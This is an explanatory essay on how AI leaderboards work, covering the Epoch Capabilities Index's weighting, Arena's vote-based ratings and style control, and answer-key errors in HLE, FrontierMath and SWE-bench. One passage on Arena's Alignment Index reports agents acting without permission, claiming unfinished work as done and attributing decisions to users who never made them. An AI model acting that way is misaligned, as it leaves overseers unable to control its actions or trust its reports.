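| Older language tests | 12 | Adversarial NLI, ARC (AI2), BBH, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, MMLU, OpenBookQA, PIQA, ScienceQA, SuperGLUE, TriviaQA, WinoGrande |
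| Not classified | 5 | CL-bench, CL-bench Life, DTBench, LMCA, Surface Evolver Bench |

The categories are approximate. WeirdML, for example, is also a coding test, and Epoch AI's list gives only the names of the five benchmarks in the last row, which aren't enough to tell what those benchmarks test.

Some of the tasks are very large. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, models can work for weeks at a time to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. EBR-bench tests whether models learn from experience by having them play a complicated board game repeatedly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little sign of such learning by July.

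A benchmark's name doesn't always reveal which of its results the index uses. For DeepResearch Bench, a test of long research reports, Ho and colleagues used citation accuracy. For GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, they used the share of countries that a model identified correctly.

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It leaves out tests with Elo ratings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. The twelve older language tests are all saturated or close to it, but Epoch AI's staff explained in replies to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that they keep old benchmarks so that the index can extend back in time.

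Developers can choose which of their results to publish, which is a risk for an index that relies on their reports. The risk is probably small for today's leading models, because they have little left to gain on 13 of the 14 benchmarks with developer-reported scores (12 older language tests and GSM8K). The exception is Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Selective reporting could matter more for models from 2023, because their positions on the scale depend on the older tests.

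The few tests in the cybersecurity row also limit the ECI's use for judging danger. Epoch AI says that the general pool has almost no cybersecurity tests, and it publishes a separate Cyber ECI that adds 34 more.

Versions of FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam appear in both the ECI and the Intelligence Index, so the two indices should agree to some extent whatever else they contain. Since its launch, the ECI has also added METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of software tasks that models can complete.

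### How much each benchmark counts

Epoch AI says that the ECI gives more weight to the benchmarks "that carry the most signal". The published curve and noise formula can be used to estimate how much more, by calculating how precisely a model's capability can be inferred from a single score.

Near a given capability, one extra ECI point raises the expected score by slope × p × (1 − p). That rise is easy to detect if scores scatter little and hard to detect if they scatter a lot. Dividing the rise by the standard deviation of the scores and squaring the result gives the information in one score:

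information ≈ slope² × p × (1 − p) / (4 × noise²)

This approximation treats the benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise as known. It measures weight in the sense that, if each score is a separate estimate of a model's capability, the fit weights each estimate roughly in proportion to the information it contains.

Near ECI 145, a model should score about 50% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI, but ARC-AGI scores rise 2.6 times as steeply with capability. If the two tests are equally noisy, their weights are proportional to the squares of their slopes, so ARC-AGI counts about seven times as much as WeirdML. With a noise level of 10 percentage points, the standard error of a capability estimate would be about 1.9 ECI points from an ARC-AGI score alone and about 5 from a WeirdML score alone.

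Suppose a model scores 70% on WeirdML and 50% on ARC-AGI. The WeirdML score alone suggests a capability of 156.0, and the ARC-AGI score alone suggests 145.4. The fit gives about 146.7, which is much closer to the ARC-AGI figure than the simple average of 150.7 is. A model with that capability should score 53% on WeirdML, so the fit treats most of the 17-percentage-point difference as noise.

Someone worried about AI speeding up AI research might want the opposite weighting, since writing machine-learning code is closer to that research than solving visual puzzles is, but the formula doesn't account for such preferences.

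The weights also change with capability. The next table adds two benchmarks. *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 corresponds to an ECI of 161.6 and one of 95% to 176, which implies a slope of about 0.20. The scores in *Interpreting ECI* suggest a difficulty of about 111 and a slope of about 0.14 for GSM8K. If a model took only these four tests and all were equally noisy, they would divide the weight as follows:

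| Benchmark | Model at ECI 125 | Model at ECI 145 | Model at ECI 165 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 59% | 1% | 0.1% |
| WeirdML | 24% | 11% | 8% |
| ARC-AGI | 16% | 78% | 6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 1% | 9% | 85% |

These figures are rough, partly because the four curves come from different versions of the fit, but the pattern is clear. Each test with a steep slope carries the most weight for models whose ability is near the test's difficulty, and less weight for more capable models. WeirdML carries some weight at every ability level, though never the most.

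Epoch AI says that performance on harder benchmarks is more informative about general capability. This is true for strong models, but FrontierMath Tier 4 is nearly useless for measuring a model at ECI 125, because the model would score about zero whether its true capability was 120 or 130.

The short formula is least accurate near the ends of the curve. At ECI 165, a model should score about 98% on ARC-AGI. If the noise level is 10 points, that score carries nearly three times as much information under the full beta distribution as under the short formula. ARC-AGI would then count about twice as much as WeirdML for that model, whereas in the table it counts slightly less. Under either calculation, ARC-AGI loses most of its seven-to-one advantage.

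Old tests can still affect a leading model's ECI. At ECI 165, the curve for GSM8K predicts a score of 99.9%. If a model scores 97%, perhaps because a few of the test's answers are wrong, its ECI falls slightly. But few leading models have scores on tests this old. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside reconstruction that uses more benchmarks, found that the tests most typical of its group of older question-answering benchmarks were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier.

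The Bayesian switch itself changed the weights. Under the older method, a score where the curve predicts 95% counted about 4% as much as a score on the same benchmark where the curve predicts 50%. Under the new noise formula it counts about 19% as much, because Epoch AI now assumes less scatter near 0% and 100%. *A benchmark is a sensor* assumes constant noise, as the older method did, and puts the uncertainty from one FrontierMath Tier 4 score at 0.75 ECI points if the score is 50% and 4 points if it is 95%. Under the new formula, the second figure would be about 1.7.

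One extra percentage point on a test moves a model's ECI in proportion to the test's slope divided by its squared noise. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally noisy, a point on ARC-AGI moves the ECI 2.6 times as much as a point on WeirdML, rather than seven times. The ratio is smaller because a point on WeirdML stands for a larger difference in capability.

### What noise means for an unusual test

Equal noise is only a convenient assumption for these examples. Halving a benchmark's noise quadruples its weight, so noise can matter more than slope.

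A benchmark with many questions can still be imprecise. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, so chance alone would move a model's score by less than half a percentage point. But if a model does unusually well or badly on MMLU for its general level, the fit also counts that as noise, and extra questions don't reduce it. The formula doesn't include the number of questions. Ho and colleagues used a single average score per benchmark because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Using these averages is the main difference between their method and ordinary item response theory.

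The fit estimates how noisy a benchmark is by checking how closely its scores follow the capabilities that all the benchmarks together imply. A benchmark that measures something different from the rest gets a high noise estimate or a shallow slope, so it counts for less than one that agrees with them. This is reasonable if the aim is to find what the tests have in common, which is why Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test. However, a very accurate test of an unusual skill could have hardly any influence. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field.

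Weights also differ between models because models have scores on different benchmarks. The Rosetta Stone paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, out of a possible 6,802, or about seven per model. If nobody has run a model on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI has no weight in that model's ECI, and the benchmarks it does have scores on count for more.

Ho and colleagues think that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks. Few models have done well on these tests yet, so most of the scores are on the flat lower part of the curve, which makes it hard to tell where the middle is.

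### Several tests of the same skill

The fit treats every score as independent evidence about a model's capability, but surprising scores on two coding tests often have the same cause. A model with extra training in coding, for example, will probably score higher than expected on both.

As an extreme case, Ho and colleagues point out that if someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the index counts it roughly twice, even though the questions and answers are the same. Epoch AI avoids the most obvious form of this double counting by using only the newer score when a model has taken both versions of a FrontierMath benchmark. But ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 enter the fit separately, as do OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0.

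Adding tests that are merely similar can change a model's ECI even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model's coding is 6 ECI points better than its general level. If it has taken four equally informative tests and one is a coding test, its ECI is 1.5 points above its general level. If it then takes four more equally informative coding tests, so that five of the eight test coding, its ECI is 3.75 points above.

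Its interval also narrows by about 30%, as it would if the number of independent scores rose from four to eight, even though the new tests mostly repeat old information. For example, if the errors on the five coding tests had a correlation of 0.5, the five together would provide as much information about general capability as 1.7 independent tests.

The estimated noise levels could make this worse. When many tests of one skill agree, they pull the estimated capabilities towards that skill. Their scores then fit the curve well and look precise, which gives them even more weight, while tests of other skills look noisier.

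There is some evidence that real models deviate from the curve in such patterns. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench. According to Epoch AI, in September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 was 3 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on software but 2 points behind it overall. A pool with more software tests could plausibly have put Fable 5.1 ahead overall.

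Adding benchmarks therefore helps when they cover new skills or new levels of difficulty, but it doesn't automatically improve an index. Epoch AI says it looks for diverse benchmarks, but the supply limits its choice. Coding and mathematics have many tests with plenty of published scores, while other kinds of work have far fewer.

### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic used its own version of the ECI in the risk evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary of those evaluations. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, says Anthropic copied Epoch AI's code and added its own private benchmarks. This version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

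The public index depends on whichever scores exist, and a new model may have only a few at first. But with the extra tests, Anthropic can run its models on hundreds of tests before release, including some that other companies have never seen and can't train on.

Relatively few shared scores link the private tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Suppose only three models have taken both kinds of test. If the public data rate those models 2 points too high, every private test will look about 2 points harder than it is, and every model that Anthropic rates mainly on private tests will also be rated about 2 points too high. Adding more private tests wouldn't help, because they would have the same error. Comparisons between two Claude models that took the same private tests are much more reliable, because the error is nearly the same for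 both and mostly cancels out.

Related tests could also be a larger problem in the internal ECI than in the public index, because its hundreds of tests come from one company. If many of them cover the work Anthropic cares about most, such as coding, the internal ECI will give that work more weight and its intervals may be too narrow. Outsiders can't check this without knowing what the tests are.

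## What Arena ratings measure

Visitors to Arena's site choose the models' tasks, and the kinds of request they make most often count the most in the ratings. The ratings don't come from a list of tests, so they have no table of weights.

Arena ratings are based on battles, in which a visitor writes a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Arena shows the models' names only after the vote and ignores any votes cast after that. The launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), reported 4,700 valid votes after about a week. LMSYS is the research group that started the site, which later became a company called LMArena and then Arena. By 22 November 2026, Arena had 9.2 million votes on its text board alone, covering 427 models.

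### From votes to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. On a chess-style scale, the probability that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above its opponent has about a 64% chance of winning, because 10^(−0.25) is 0.56 and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, that 64% could come from 54 wins, 20 ties and 26 losses in 100 battles. Arena's short description of its scale doesn't mention base 10, but that is the convention in the chess ratings the scale imitates. With the natural base *e*, a 100-point gap would mean a 56% chance.

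Chess itself uses the Elo system, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

With K set to 32, a player who beats an equal opponent gains 16 points. Recent games count more than old ones, which suits people, whose strength changes. A fixed AI model doesn't get better or worse between battles, so Arena fits all the votes at once and their order makes no difference. It also gives each battle less weight if its models appear often, so popular models don't dominate the fit.

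On 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,527 points, followed by the second-placed model with 1,520. The tenth-placed model had 1,501. By the formula, the leader should beat the runner-up in about 51 battles out of 100 and the tenth-placed model in about 54.

Gaps this small can easily be noise. On LMArena's *Text Arena* board from October 2025, a Claude Opus 4.1 entry with 9,408 votes had a margin of error of 7 points either way. Arena therefore publishes a "rank spread" next to each rank, which gives the model's best and worst possible ranks. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above the model's own. The worst is the number of models, including itself, whose interval reaches above the bottom of the model's own.

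### What people ask about

About a third of the prompts qualify as "hard", and 5.5% meet the stricter "expert" standard for specific questions that need deep reasoning, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for November 2025. The best figure on topics for the text board comes from *Chatbot Arena*, a 2024 presentation by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in which coding accounted for 280,000 of 1.5 million votes, or 19%. Arena now also sorts prompts into eight occupational groups, such as law and government, medicine, and entertainment, but the changelog doesn't give shares for these groups or for languages. In the site's early data, about 77% of the prompts were in English and 5% in Chinese, but that mix may have changed a lot since then.

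These shares work much like weights, so a large improvement on difficult prompts can barely change the overall rating. Suppose a new model beats an old one 70% of the time on expert prompts, a gap of about 147 points, and 50% of the time on all others. Its overall win rate is then 51.1%, a lead of about 8 points.

Something like this may have happened to Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.6 joined the text board in February 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, yet on 22 November the older model had 1,503 points and the newer one 1,502. According to its heading, the board ranks models on "everyday chat", and most everyday requests probably no longer reveal differences between strong models. The two entries also used different effort settings, so their scores aren't a clean comparison of the models.

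The mix can change without any announcement of new weights. In 2023, an older version of GPT-4 was outperforming its replacement, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) listed a change in users' prompts and voting as one possible explanation. A larger change came in May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from the 10% of ordinary one-model chats that it had been turning into battles. These battles have longer and harder prompts with more coding, so difficult work now counts for somewhat more.

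Arena also removes some votes. In July 2025 it limited how often the most common prompts could count, which removed around 10% of votes. Another filter drops conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering (under 4% of votes). Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

Less is known about the voters. Arena describes them as a global community of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. They choose to take part, so they aren't a random sample of AI users.

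### The case for votes

Arena avoids several problems of fixed tests. Developers can't train in advance on questions that users haven't written yet. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a set of 128,287 Arena comparisons, different pairs of models almost never get the same prompt, according to its data page. Benchmarks with fixed answer keys can leak or contain mistakes; the first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers had a 43% error rate.

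Votes can also cover requests that have no right answer. The person who asked can usually tell which of two condolence letters is better, or which explanation of a tax form is easier to follow. Chiang and colleagues call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" for this reason. Arena ratings have no maximum, but they stop separating models if voters can't see any difference between them.

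AI judges are a cheaper substitute for human judges, and AA-Briefcase uses them to produce its Elo ratings. But Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than humans choose those same answers.

### Style control

People tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, and a model can write those without being more helpful. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) added a correction called style control. It measures four differences between the two answers in a battle: length, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. These go into the same regression as the ratings:

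log-odds that A wins = rating gap + β₁ × length difference + β₂ × header difference + β₃ × bold difference + β₄ × list difference

Here the rating gap is in log-odds rather than points. The length difference is relative, so 600 words against 400 counts the same as 300 against 200. The regression estimates the β values and the ratings together from all the battles. A style-controlled rating therefore predicts which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

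Length mattered far more than the other three features. Its coefficient in the original analysis was about 0.25 for each standard deviation of difference. Between two equally good models, an answer that was one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time, as if its model were rated 43 points higher. A 43-point lead is larger than the gap between first and tenth place on the November 2026 board.

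Arena reported that the correction moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models and substantially raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Style control later became the default on the text board. On the search board, launched in August 2025, Arena soon returned to ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings because style affected those votes differently.

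It's unclear how much of the length effect a rating should remove. A longer answer may win because it includes a warning or a worked example that the shorter one left out, and the regression can count some of that benefit as style. The regression can also miss the effect of flattery or a confident tone, which a count of words or bullet points doesn't measure.

Arena has since used the same technique for two other biases, adding a term to the regression for each. In battles taken from ordinary chats, voters favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation.

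### Errors that voters miss

In an early check by Arena's founders, graduate students carefully reviewed a sample of battles and looked up facts. The students agreed with users' votes roughly 72% to 83% of the time. They disagreed with users more often than with each other, and the founders attributed most of the difference to users overlooking factual errors in GPT-4's answers.

A much larger study came in July 2026, when Arena checked more than 2 million factual claims from about 170,000 battles. Software split each answer into separate claims, and AI agents searched the web to estimate how likely each claim was to be true. The answer whose claims had the higher average likelihood won a "factuality battle". When only one answer made checkable claims, it lost if they were false overall and tied otherwise.

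On the text board, 87% of the claims were true, and answers averaged five claims each. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in the same answers, so the real share should be lower, but voters would still see false claims regularly.

The models' factuality ratings correlated positively but only weakly with their ratings from votes. As factuality got more weight, OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, Anthropic's and Google's models fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply.

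The correlation could be weak even if voters recognize errors. A user may notice a small mistake and still prefer that answer because it solves the problem, and a voter can't penalize a mistake that both answers share. But a high rating isn't good evidence that a model is accurate. Arena now offers a combined ranking in which factuality counts for 25%, although at launch users had to turn it on, and the standard ratings still didn't include factuality.

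### Private testing and access to data

The best-known criticism of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion* by Singh and colleagues (2025), who analyzed about two million battles. They found that some companies could privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the highest-rated of many versions raises a score even if they are all equally good. A rating based on 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum for a stable rating, has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest-rated of 27 identical versions would by chance be rated about 22 points too high on average, enough to lift the tenth-placed model on the November board to second. If the versions really differ, the company can also pick the one that Arena's voters like most. That part of the gain reflects voters' actual preferences, but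 it may not carry over to other uses.

The second complaint was about unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. They then trained a model on different amounts of Arena data and tested it on Arena-Hard, in which an AI judges answers to 500 prompts. The model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with the most.

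LMArena disputed both points. According to its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and it had always been to publish results only for publicly available models. LMArena also objected that a gain on Arena-Hard isn't a gain on Arena, because Arena-Hard uses no human votes.

The second objection is correct, and the 112% is not a change in Arena ratings. But Arena's own later work supports the underlying concern that training on its data helps a model on its leaderboards. In October 2026, Arena reported that it had trained an image model, FLUX.2-dev, partly on 5 million Arena votes, and that the model had reached second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. The training also used explicit rubrics, so the votes may not fully explain the ranking.

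Arena trained a scoring model on past votes and used it to rate new text models before people had voted on them. It publishes these ratings under the label "AutoEval" until enough people have voted. The scoring model's ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from later human votes. Voters' tastes are evidently regular enough for software to learn, so a company with a lot of voting data could train a model to suit them, even though every prompt is new.

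Arena has changed some of its rules since the criticism. Since September 2025, it has marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until they receive enough new votes after release. The new votes should remove most of the 22 points gained by luck, but not the advantage of choosing the version that voters like best. Since July 2025, the regression has also used an improved correction for unequal numbers of battles, which makes the ratings fairer but doesn't give smaller developers more data. Singh and colleagues had also complained that Arena dropped models without telling their developers, and Arena now lists the models it has retired from battles.

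Companies still test models privately on Arena. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, they may test several versions before release, and Arena shares conversation data from those tests with them. At least 20% of battles must be between public models only. Arena also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, which gives it a financial interest in good relations with them. Arena says its annualized revenue reached $100 million within eight months.

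### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. The score came from an "experimental" version that Meta had not released. When Arena tested the released version, it ranked 32nd.

In a statement on the episode, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could judge the answers themselves.

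The episode is good evidence that a company can tune a model to Arena voters' preferences, because the two versions were closely related but ranked about 30 places apart. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from style and how much from more helpful answers.

Today the same switch would break Arena's rules. A company that wants a rating on release day must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. The rules became stricter again during 2026. The 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let a company choose the system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) used to test a public model. The current version has dropped that sentence.

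### How few votes can change first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2025) examines how many votes must be deleted to change the top-ranked model. The researchers used a fast approximation to find the most influential votes, deleted them and refitted the ratings. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two was enough. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared answers to carefully written questions, it took 83 deletions, about 3% of the total.

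For two votes out of 57,477, about 0.003%, to matter, the leaders must have been almost exactly tied. The percentage also exaggerates the ranking's weakness, because most of the votes in the total are between other models. If a model with 10,000 votes led by 7 points, as Gemini 4 Carbon did, erasing its lead would require deleting roughly 200 of its wins. That is 2% of its own votes but only 0.002% of the 9.2 million on the board.

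The study shows that first place can depend on a handful of people. It looked for the most damaging deletions possible, so it doesn't predict how often rankings will change by accident. Since then, the larger number of votes and the filter for abnormal voters have probably made first place less likely to depend on so few people. The rank spread now shows near-ties, though headlines about a new number one seldom include it.

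### Boards for code, images and agents

The text board is the one that people usually mean by "Arena", but there are now many others:

| Boards | What users ask for | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Everyday chat | Votes |
| Search | Answers that draw on the web | Votes |
| Vision and Document | Questions about images or uploaded PDFs | Votes |
| Code | Websites, full applications, 3D games and simulations | Votes |
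| Image and Video | New pictures and clips, or edits to existing ones | Votes |
| Agent | Jobs with many steps and tools | Four signals from each model's sessions |

The Agent board, launched in June 2026, scores models on four signals instead of using battles and Bradley-Terry. Each user works with one randomly chosen model, sometimes for hundreds of turns. Arena measures how often users confirm that a task is finished and whether they praise the model more than they complain. It also measures steerability, which is how well the model follows instructions and responds to corrections, and bash reliability, which is how rarely it makes mistakes at the command line. The overall score is the plain average of the four.

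Random assignment should give every model about the same mix of jobs, so a difference in average results is probably due to the model. If users could choose their own model, a popular one might get harder jobs and look worse. The system can switch models when a response is about to fail, which makes the comparison slightly less fair.

The tasks differ from those on the text board. In one week before the launch, Arena recorded 160,480 agent tasks. Writing and debugging code made up 26% of them, research 11%, planning and brainstorming 11%, image and video work 10%, and creating documents 9%.

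Arena has already had to fix several of the signals. The original steerability score measured only how a model responded after a user corrected it, so a model got no credit for being right the first time. The command-line score had a similar flaw, because it measured only how fast a model recovered from errors. Arena changed both in the autumn. In November it dropped a fifth signal, which recorded calls to tools that don't exist, because leading models now rarely make such calls, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, a copy of Arena's announcements. The same update tied the scores to a fixed group of established models. Before that, a model's score could fall just because better models had joined.

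Three of the four signals, which make up three quarters of the score, still depend on how users react. Arena's separate Alignment Index, introduced in October, measures how often agents act without permission, claim to have finished work they haven't done, or attribute decisions to users who never made them. At first it relied on users objecting to such behavior. In November, Arena switched to having AI judges from several companies read each sampled session in full, and most models' failure rates rose. Arena had also redefined some borderline cases, so the increase isn't entirely due to problems users had missed, but it says the full reviews catch unauthorized actions that users never noticed. Ordinary votes are also limited by what users notice, because voters can't penalize a model for problems they don't see or that appear only later.

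## Errors, leaked questions and software effects in the component tests

A fixed test depends on its answer key and grading software rather than on voters noticing mistakes. Reviewers who checked Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified question by question found faults in all four, including in 42% of FrontierMath's problems.

### Knowledge questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, and 41% of the questions are in mathematics. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer, such as the number of paired tendons supported by a small bone near a hummingbird's tail. The grader checks only the final answer.

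The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the exam with nearly 1,000 outside experts, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes. Human reviewers saw an exact-answer question only if all the leading models of the time had answered it incorrectly, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one had answered it correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this screening.

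This filter keeps hard questions, but it also concentrates mistakes. If the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right one appears to fail, and the question passes the filter. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and all of them got through, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. The reviewers probably missed many wrong answers, because the organizers didn't expect them to verify every solution fully.

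Before release, the organizers audited the test by having students from top American universities solve a sample of 200 questions. They then fixed or removed the kinds of question that caused trouble and repeated the audit with a new sample. They estimate that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions, though with a sample of 200, the true figure could plausibly be from 10% to 20%.

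FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI for science, reported a higher error rate for biology and chemistry. It used human reviewers and AI, and judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading based on the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up 18% of the exam's questions, so errors at that rate would affect about 5% of the exam.

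The exam's makers put the rate at about 18% for a biology, chemistry and health subset, using several reviewers per question. The rate rose to 25% when they counted every question on which even one expert dissented, so much of the gap between 18% and 29% seems to come from differences in method. Some of the questions rest on contributors' own laboratory work, so an answer may be correct without support in the literature, but few outsiders can check it.

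Several groups have tried to correct the exam. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the exam in two stages and revised faulty items because they were concerned that such items distort comparisons between models. The exam's makers then produced HLE-Diamond, the cleaned version that the Intelligence Index now uses. The ECI still listed the original exam in September 2026.

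Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. Artificial Analysis ran the original exam on its 2,158 text-only questions, while more than a quarter of HLE-Diamond's questions include images. A model's score could therefore change for reasons other than the corrected answers.

GPQA Diamond, which the Intelligence Index dropped in September, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its makers wanted questions that a clever person couldn't answer with a search engine. Experts with or working toward a doctorate in the field scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34% with unlimited internet access, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. (These figures come from the larger GPQA set, from which the makers picked the Diamond questions partly because experts had agreed on the answers.)

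LabIndex, a website about AI benchmarks, reports that the best models have reached 94.3% and cites an Epoch AI estimate that 5% to 10% of the questions are invalid. If a model answered every valid question correctly and guessed on the invalid ones, a score of 94.3% would imply that about 7.6% were invalid. A model at that level could gain almost nothing more except by matching wrong answers in the key. Each question is worth half a percentage point, so faulty questions could easily account for the last few points separating the leading models.

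### Mathematics

A FrontierMath answer is a short Python function that returns a number or another mathematical object, and the model doesn't have to prove it's correct. The model can run code and reason for up to a million tokens (pieces of words), but it must submit an answer after 660,000. A typical problem would take a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest would take days.

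Grading only the result lets a model solve a problem in a way its author didn't intend. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set. It appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Finding the paper is a useful research skill, but a different one from deriving the result.

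For a long time, Epoch AI thought that few FrontierMath problems were faulty. Mathematicians reviewed each problem, and second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one in 20, a rate Epoch AI compared to those of other major benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives a 7% estimate from the original release. It counts three kinds of fault: ambiguity that makes a problem unanswerable, a wrong answer in the key, and a defective checking script.

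Epoch AI's testing of new models revealed some faults. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two problems on which GPT-5.2 Pro was wrongly denied credit. Tier 4 has 48 private problems, so correcting the two errors raised the model's score by about 4 percentage points.

The full extent became clear in 2026. On 11 May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that people would check the flags. After the human review, the figure was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of all problems, and version 2 came out on 12 June with these changes:

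| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Problems removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems left | 295 | 43 |
| Error rate in version 1, according to Epoch AI | 43% | 40% |

Human second reviews found errors in 5% of problems, while the later review found them in 42%. One likely reason for the gap is that solving one of these problems from scratch can take an expert days, so a second reviewer may have read the author's solution and checked that it looked right. By 2026, AI models could attempt every problem many times. If several strong models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, a reviewer would know to check that problem.

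The errors also change the meaning of older results. In the article with the 7% estimate, Epoch AI calculated that the models of the day could solve at most about 70% of the problems, even with many attempts. If every faulty problem was impossible to get right, no model could have scored above 57% on Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on those tiers would then mean it solved 88% of the sound problems. The true figure may be a little lower, because a model could sometimes match a faulty answer key by reading an ambiguous question the way its author did.

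Scores rose in version 2 but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of online posts. One would expect this if most faulty problems had lowered every model's score. The earlier version still ranked models reasonably well, but it badly understated how much of the mathematics they could do.

### Coding

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix reported faults in real open-source programs. To pass a task, the model must change the code so that the repository's hidden tests for that fault succeed, without breaking other tests. The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 repositories, all written mainly in Python. The web framework Django supplies 231 tasks, and five repositories supply 83%. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can fix faults in Django, but much weaker evidence that it can, say,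 design a new program in another language.

The tests can accept a change that doesn't fix the fault or reject one that does. *UTBoost* (Yu et al., 2025) added tests to SWE-bench and found 345 faulty changes that the original tests had accepted. Correcting the results changed 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard and the rank of 11 of them.

Other tests are too strict and reject code changes that work. For example, a test might require a function name that the task description never mentions. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found such flaws in the tests for at least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark. If all the other tasks were sound, a perfect programmer who couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%. Leading models were already scoring about 80%.

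Some tasks also contain their own solutions. Aleithan and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, studied the larger benchmark from which OpenAI selected the Verified tasks. In about a third of the successes they examined, the bug report or its comments contained the solution. They judged another 31% suspicious because the tests were weak. Excluding these cases lowered one GPT-4 agent's success rate from 12.5% to 4.0%. That agent was weak by today's standards, so leaked solutions probably account for a smaller share of the tasks current models solve.

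OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after auditing the benchmark. It had found flawed tests, and also that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the original human fixes or details of the task descriptions from memory. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. The ECI still includes SWE-bench Verified.

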